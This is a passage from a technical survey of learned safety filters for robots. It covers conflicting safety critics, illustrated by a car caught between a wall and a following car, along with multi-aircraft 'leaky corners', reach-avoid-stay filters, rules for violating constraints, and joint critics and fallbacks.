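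They replayed recorded movements on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Some of these movements had originally missed the bin. When the camera images were ten steps old, their filter prevented twice as many misses as the best of the other filters. Searching for the lowest value raised the time per step to about 40 ms, and in simulation the added caution left more tasks unfinished.

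Better predictions don't help if the encoder has discarded the information about the danger. Mootz and colleagues placed a block in a simulated maze, where a planner used a world model to steer a ball. The camera images showed the block, but the latent state did not preserve it. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, a filter on this latent state never both accepted the safe action and rejected the unsafe one.

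They then set each filter's threshold so that it accepted about 2 percent of unsafe actions. The filter on the world model's latent state rejected 30.2 percent of safe actions, and the ball reached 39 percent of the reachable goals. With a separate encoder trained only on safety labels, the filter rejected 16.1 percent of safe actions, and the ball reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, as many as without a filter. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training did not help, and that filter rejected 31.8 percent of safe actions. These filters used trained classifiers and did not predict future states at runtime, but a look-ahead filter that starts from the same latent state would also lack information about the block.

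## Filtering with several critics that can conflict

Most robots have to avoid several kinds of failure at once. A designer could train one safety critic for each kind and accept only the actions that pass all of them. Adding a requirement would then only mean training another critic. But each critic's value assumes that the robot will afterwards do whatever best avoids that critic's kind of failure, and doing so may cause another kind.

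### A wall ahead and a follower behind

The car is again 2 m from the wall and approaching it at 1.5 m/s. A second car now follows 0.4 m behind at a constant 1.5 m/s, even if the first car brakes. The wall critic's value is still 0.875. The follower critic's margin is the gap between the cars, and its value is 0.4 because the gap stays at 0.4 m if the first car keeps its speed.

Both values are positive, yet a collision is unavoidable. The follower is 2.4 m from the wall and will reach it in 1.6 s, with the first car between them. Neither value reflects this, because one holds only if the car brakes and the other only if it doesn't.

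Let w be the distance to the wall, d the gap and s the car's speed. If the car has slowed below 1.5 m/s, it loses another (1.5 - s)²/2 metres of the gap while it speeds up again. The two values are therefore

V_wall = w - s²/2 and V_follower = d - (1.5 - s)²/2.

Braking fully for half a second keeps V_wall at 0.875 and lowers V_follower to 0.15, so both critics accept it at first. They can't keep agreeing, however. The distances w and d always add up to 2.4 - 1.5t, where t is the time in seconds, and the two squared terms together subtract at least 0.5625, which happens at a speed of 0.75 m/s. The sum of the values is therefore at most

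1.8375 - 1.5t.

If the car reverses or drives faster than the follower, the sum is even lower. An action that passes both critics' tests leads to a state where both values are at least zero. At 1.5 s the sum is at most -0.41, so no action chosen at 1.0 s can pass both tests, whatever the car did before. The table shows one way the car can end up in this situation.

| Time | Distance to wall | Gap | Speed | Wall critic accepts | Follower critic accepts | Action |
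|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.000 m | 0.400 m | 1.5 m/s | u ≥ -0.14 | every u | 1 |
| 0.5 s | 1.375 m | 0.275 m | 1.0 m/s | u ≥ -0.54 | u ≤ -0.30 | -0.4 |
| 1.0 s | 0.825 m | 0.075 m | 1.2 m/s | u ≥ 0.79 | u ≤ -0.60 | none passes |

At 1.0 s, both values are still positive, at 0.105 and 0.03. The wall critic accepts only hard braking and the follower critic accepts only acceleration, so no action satisfies both.

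### The minimum of the values is an upper bound

Let m₁ and m₂ be the smallest values that two margins reach under some behaviour. The joint value is the best result that a single behaviour can achieve for both:

V_joint = max over behaviours of min{ m₁, m₂ }.

No behaviour can make m₁ larger than V₁ or m₂ larger than V₂, so

V_joint ≤ min{ V₁, V₂ }.

The same holds for Q. An action is unsafe if any exact critic rejects it, but it may still be unsafe if all of them accept it. The two sides are equal when the same behaviour is best for both margins. For example, if the second danger were another wall behind the first, braking would be best for both, and the minimum would be exact.

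Separate values also suffice if failure requires two events to happen together. The system can then avoid failure by preventing either event, so it is safe whenever at least one value is non-negative. *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2016) proves an exact result of this kind for systems that split into subsystems. It does not cover the car's situation, where either event alone counts as failure, and describes that case as more complicated.

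Some filters replace the minimum with a smooth function that never exceeds it. For M values this is

-(1/β) ln( e^(-βV₁) + … + e^(-βV_M) ),

where a larger β follows the minimum more closely. With β = 4, the car's values of 0.875 and 0.4 give 0.365, which is still positive. The formula subtracts at most ln(M)/β from the minimum, whether or not the requirements conflict. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* notes, the result is cautious compared with the minimum, but the minimum itself can be too optimistic compared with the joint value.

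### Conflicts that the filter creates itself

Safety may still be possible when the set of accepted actions is empty. Suppose the follower will turn off the road in half a second, and the car is 1.25 m from the wall at 1.5 m/s with a gap of 0.4 m. Full braking is now safe because the car stops 12.5 cm before the wall and the gap is still 27.5 cm when the follower leaves. With exact critics, the wall critic accepts u ≥ 0.81 and the follower critic accepts every action.

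If the follower critic underestimates every value by 35 cm, it accepts only u ≤ 0.4. The filter then has no solution, although a safe action exists.

Exact critics can produce the same result if the filter's settings are too strict. Suppose the filter applies the Q-constraint from the quadruped section, Q ≥ κV, to each critic. With κ = 0.8, the wall constraint requires u ≥ 0.96 and the follower constraint requires u ≤ 0.64, so no action satisfies both. With κ = 0.5, any braking above 0.90 satisfies both. The argument that a single Q-constraint always has a solution relies on the fallback action, but here each critic has a different fallback, so the argument doesn't apply to the two constraints together.

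*Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) gives an example with known dynamics in which a double integrator must stay within one unit of the centre. The filter imposes 42 constraints along a predicted two-second backup manoeuvre. With simple settings for how fast each margin may shrink, the filter's optimisation problem had no solution at some states inside the set it was meant to protect. Letting the controller choose one shared rate for all 42 constraints resolved this. Mousavi and colleagues instead choose separate rates for different regions of the state space. They study linear systems in which several constraints bound the action in the same direction, as the wall and the follower do.

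A designer can test for overly strict settings by lowering κ to zero. If the conflict remains, it is either real or due to critic error, and the designer can't tell which from the critics alone. A simulated run that satisfies both requirements from the same state would prove that the conflict isn't real, but a failed run would prove little, since another behaviour might have succeeded.

An ordinary solver reports only that the program is infeasible. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) derives a test that identifies the interaction causing the conflict by comparing the control that the constraints require with what the actuators can supply. The test applies to barrier-function filters, whose constraints have a known form, not to general Q-networks.

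### Three aircraft and the leaky corner

Reachability researchers use the term "leaky corner" for the states that are in every separate safe set but not in the true joint safe set. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) shows an example with simulated air taxis, which can't fly slower than 60 knots or turn faster than 0.1 radians per second. One aircraft meets two others that are between 1.3 and 1.5 km away. Each pair could avoid a collision if the third aircraft were absent, but with all three trying to keep apart, they still come closer than the required distance. Critic error can't explain this, because Choi and colleagues calculated the pairwise values from known dynamics on a grid.

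Calculating the joint value for every possible group of aircraft is intractable, so the method is designed to keep aircraft out of situations where conflicts can arise. It computes a conflict range for each type of vehicle, which is the distance beyond which an aircraft can avoid another even if the other makes the worst possible manoeuvres. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, the range is 4,600 feet.

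Choi and colleagues prove that an aircraft's constraints don't conflict if each pair is safe by itself and at most one other aircraft is within this range. The aircraft and its near neighbour can cooperate to avoid each other, while all the others can stay clear whatever the first aircraft does. The proof covers only that aircraft's constraints, so its neighbours' manoeuvres may still interfere with one another.

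The method has three layers:

- A policy trained by reinforcement learning receives a penalty when more than one neighbour is within the conflict range and approaching.
- A priority rule selects the neighbour with the lowest pairwise value.
- A barrier-function filter corrects the action for that neighbour only.

The priority rule can choose badly if decisions are too far apart in time. In the car example, the follower has the lower value, so the filter would check only the follower and allow full acceleration. Half a second later, the car could no longer stop before the wall. With steps of 0.05 s, V_wall would drop below 0.4 after four steps, and the filter would switch to the wall while the car still had room to stop.

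The air-taxi tests covered eight routes merging into one, and two crossing routes with 16 aircraft. The table compares the full method with a policy trained without regard to safety, over 25 random runs each. A near-collision is a recorded time step in which two aircraft are closer than the required distance.

| Scenario | Policy training | Near-collisions | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No safety | 0.055% | 676 s |
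| Merging | Full method | 0.021% | 451 s |
| Crossing | No safety | 0.058% | 987 s |
| Crossing | Full method | 0.056% | 661 s |

The full method saved a lot of time in both scenarios but clearly reduced near-collisions only in the merging scenario. Some near-collisions remained even with exact pairwise values.

In a separate test, Choi and colleagues trained their layered method and DG-PPO, which learns barriers and a policy without a model, on four simulated drones. With four drones in a larger space, DG-PPO had near-collisions in 0.04 percent of time steps. With eight drones exchanging places between two lines, this rose to 9.1 percent, while the layered method had none. DG-PPO's barriers and policy both had to generalize to more drones, so the test doesn't show how much of the increase came from conflicting constraints.

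### Two Q-functions that take turns

The filter in *Winning a Won Game*, which made the quadruped jump a gap, uses two learned Q-functions but does not require an action to satisfy both at once. Its task is to reach a target safely and never leave it, which Oh and colleagues call strict reach-avoid-stay. "Strict" means that the system may not enter and leave the target before settling there.

Let ℓ(x) be a target margin, which is at least zero inside the target. Oh and colleagues first train a stay critic with

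Q_stay = min{ g(x), ℓ(x), V_stay(x′) }.

V_stay is at least zero where the robot can remain safely inside the target forever. They then freeze this critic and train a reach critic, whose goal is not the target itself but the states with V_stay ≥ 0:

Q_reach = min{ g_R(x), max{ V_stay(x), V_reach(x′) } },

g_R(x) = min{ g(x), max{ -ℓ(x), V_stay(x) } }.

The margin g_R is negative in two cases: the robot has failed, or it is inside the target but can't stay there safely.

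Suppose the car's target is the last metre before the wall. If the car coasts, it enters the target at 1.5 m/s and needs 1.125 m to stop, so it hits the wall. A critic that checked only whether the car reaches the target safely would accept coasting, because the task counts as complete once the car enters the target. The reach critic accepts only behaviour that lets the car enter at 1.41 m/s or less, slow enough to stop within the metre.

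At runtime, if V_stay is negative, the filter considers the actions that satisfy Q_reach ≥ β(V_reach) under the worst disturbance and chooses the one nearest to the proposal. Otherwise, it applies the same kind of constraint to Q_stay. With exact values, the active constraint always has a solution, because the corresponding fallback action has a Q equal to V. While the reach constraint is active, V_reach stays at or above zero. Once V_stay reaches zero, the stay constraint keeps it at or above zero, so the filter never switches back to the reach constraint. The guarantee excludes certain states outside the stay set where V_reach is exactly zero, which Oh and colleagues assume form only a thin boundary.

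The two requirements can't conflict because the reach critic is trained with the stay critic's value as its goal. This training also passes the stay critic's errors on to the reach critic. If the learned V_stay is too high, the reach critic leads the robot toward landings the robot can't hold, and the filter switches to the stay constraint too early.

Oh and colleagues also tested a filter whose critic measures only whether the robot can reach the target safely. The table compares it with the failure-avoiding and reach-avoid-stay filters. Each filter was tested in 1,000 simulated races and 1,000 simulated jumps. An overtake counted only if the car kept its lead for five seconds.

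| What the critic measures | Races without collision | Overtakes per race | Two-lap time | Safe jump episodes | Crossed the gap | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding failure | 98.2% | 1.0 | 111 s | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reaching the target safely | 56.8% | 3.6 | 116 s | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reaching it and staying | 98.0% | 9.6 | 97 s | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

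Without the stay critic (middle row), the quadruped crossed the gap about as often as with it but frequently fell during or after the landing, and the car could collide or lose its lead soon after passing an opponent.

The theory guarantees that the robot can still reach the target, but the robot may never do so. In the parking example, the task policy could stop the car 1.5 m from the wall and leave it there forever without violating the reach constraint.

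*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows that even an action with the highest Q can put off a task indefinitely. In its example, a system has to reach state 1 at some point and can move there from state 0 at any time. Waiting never makes the task impossible, so waiting and moving have the same Q. A time limit removes the problem.

So and colleagues build one Q-function for a whole list of requirements, such as collecting a key before opening a door and never hitting a wall, instead of taking the minimum of separate values. That minimum can be positive even when the requirements can't all be met. For example, a robot with enough fuel to reach either of two destinations, but not both, has a positive value for each. Their method rewrites many, but not all, combinations of requirements as a single nested task and uses that task's best policy as the fallback.

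So and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated agents in a grid that had to stay exactly two cells apart while completing a list of jobs. One agent's policy went for coffee or tea instead of following the list. A filter that enforced only the safety rules kept the agents safe but deadlocked, while the filter for the full list led them to complete it. The grid was small enough that they could solve the problem for both agents together.

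### Deciding which requirement to violate

When no action satisfies every critic, the filter still has to output an action. The table shows several rules for choosing one for the car at 1.0 s, ignoring the task policy's proposal. A critic's shortfall is how far its Q is below zero.

| Rule | Action | Wall shortfall | Follower shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | 0.38 | 0.24 m | 0.24 m |
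| Slack, equal weights | 0.47 | 0.18 m | 0.28 m |
| Slack, wall weighted ten times | 0.73 | 0.03 m | 0.39 m |
| Wall first | 0.79 | 0 | 0.42 m |
| Follower first | -0.60 | 0.98 m | 0 |

*Exact Feasibility Certification* uses the best-worst-case rule when no allocation of responsibility between the robots works. FAITH's loss also favours the least predicted harm, but it uses a single critic. With several critics, a compromise can be worse than favouring one critic. After braking at 0.38, the car can avoid neither the wall nor the follower, whereas braking at 0.79 would still let it stop before the wall.

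Ju and colleagues allow slack on a single constraint when their critics disagree. With several constraints, each gets its own slack, and the weights determine which one is relaxed. *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) gives urgent constraints large weights, so most of the violation falls on the constraints for more distant neighbours. The relaxed constraints can then no longer make the program infeasible, but the filter no longer guarantees any of them. With the squared penalty in the table, the wall constraint still falls 3 cm short even with ten times the weight. Choosing the weights also means deciding how many centimetres of one violation are as bad as one centimetre of another.

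A strict priority order avoids that trade. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that should avoid collisions first, stay on the road second and obey the speed limit third. The filter finds the actions that satisfy the most important requirement, then looks among these for actions that satisfy the next. It doesn't allow even a tiny violation of a higher requirement to prevent a large violation of a lower one. The order also has to suit every situation, or the designer needs a rule for changing it.

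All these rules affect only the current action. They can't restore safety once the joint value is negative, and they don't stop the system from entering such a state while every separate value is still positive.

### One critic for the combined margin

The direct way to learn the joint value is to train one critic on the margin

g(x) = min{ g₁(x), g₂(x) }.

The critic's target then measures how close a single behaviour comes to any of the failures. An exact critic would give the car a negative value at 0 s, one second before the separate critics first disagree. If there were a side road just ahead, the filter would make the car take it. The separate critics could let the car drive past it, because each would still assign a safe value to staying on the road.

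Oh and colleagues already train their critics this way. The racing car's margin is the smaller of its distances to the track boundary and the opponent. The jumping quadruped's margin combines a height, an angle and a contact force, and they normalize these because the units differ. Multiplying one margin by a positive number doesn't change which states are safe, but it changes how the critic ranks actions and how early a Q-constraint intervenes.

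A combined critic must be retrained whenever a requirement is added. Its input must describe every danger, and its training must cover combinations of dangers. Its single output value also doesn't identify which requirement is at risk, so a filter can't apply a priority order when the value is negative.

Manda, Chen and Fazlyab (2024), in *Domain Adaptive Safety Filters via Deep Operator Learning*, reduce the need for retraining by giving the network the obstacles' positions and sizes as inputs. The network learns a barrier for the minimum of the obstacle margins. Very few actions may be acceptable near the edge of the largest safe set, so training includes a penalty that makes the filter more likely to have a solution. Both the training and the filter require known control-affine dynamics.

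Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that such a network has to solve a family of safety problems, and that its errors can make unsafe states look safe in rare arrangements of obstacles. They cap the margin so that obstacles beyond a known distance can't affect the value. The network then needs only a window around the robot as input and can be trained on small scenes. They also design its output so that the remaining errors tend to underestimate safety.

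### One fallback for all requirements

A joint fallback is a single policy trained to satisfy all the requirements at once. Combining separate fallbacks doesn't produce one. For example, the wall fallback brakes fully and the follower fallback accelerates fully, but averaging them makes the car coast into the wall.

Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, use a joint fallback for groups of robots that can't coordinate their actions at each step. They learn one barrier and one safe policy for the whole group. Each robot first looks for an action that is safe whatever the others do. If there is none, it stays close to its part of the safe policy. The permitted distance from that policy is

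Δ / (M L_h L_f),

where Δ is the group's remaining safety margin, M is the number of robots, and L_h and L_f bound how strongly the barrier reacts to the state and the state to the robot's action. This rule always leaves a permitted action within the region where the safe policy meets its conditions. However, each robot's freedom shrinks as the group grows: with ten robots, each gets a fifth of the deviation it would get with two. The designer also needs the two bounds and a probability distribution over the possible dynamics.

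A joint fallback must take over while the joint value is still non-negative. Separate critics aren't enough to determine when this holds, so the filter also needs a joint critic or a simulation of the fallback.

### Learned barriers in a crowd

*CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) combines learned safety values for a robot moving among pedestrians. It trains one network to approximate the safety value for the robot and a single moving obstacle. At runtime, it applies the network to every nearby pedestrian and merges the results with the smooth minimum described above, using β = 4. The filter then has one constraint instead of one per pedestrian, but it still needs known dynamics.

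Training on pairs is much faster. For a ground robot, the grid calculation took about 10 seconds and the training 5.5 minutes. An earlier method that approximates the joint value needed about 20 hours to generate data and 15 hours to train.

Derajić and colleagues simulated the ground robot crossing an area with 5, 10 or 15 pedestrians who didn't try to avoid it, with 100 scenarios for each number. Their filter succeeded more often than each of four planners in every case, and its lead grew with the number of pedestrians. One of the planners used the learned approximation of the joint value. A poorly learned joint value can therefore be less useful than a well-learned set of pairwise values, although the two methods also differed because one was a filter and the other a planner.

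The filter's success rate fell as the crowd grew. Derajić and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the growing difference between the merged value and the true joint value. Limited sensing and pedestrians who turn abruptly may also contribute, and the experiments don't separate these causes. The smooth minimum adds a safety margin, which can lower the smallest value by up to 0.75 m with 20 pedestrians. This doesn't solve the problem, because the size of the margin depends on how similar the values are, not on whether the evasive manoeuvres conflict.

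They also flew a small quadrotor among five other drones. Their filter prevented a collision, while two filters with a separate hand-designed barrier for each drone did not. The filters used different barriers and also combined them differently, so the flights don't show that merging the constraints is what prevented the collision. Derajić and colleagues propose replacing the fixed formula with a trained network that could approximate the joint value more closely.
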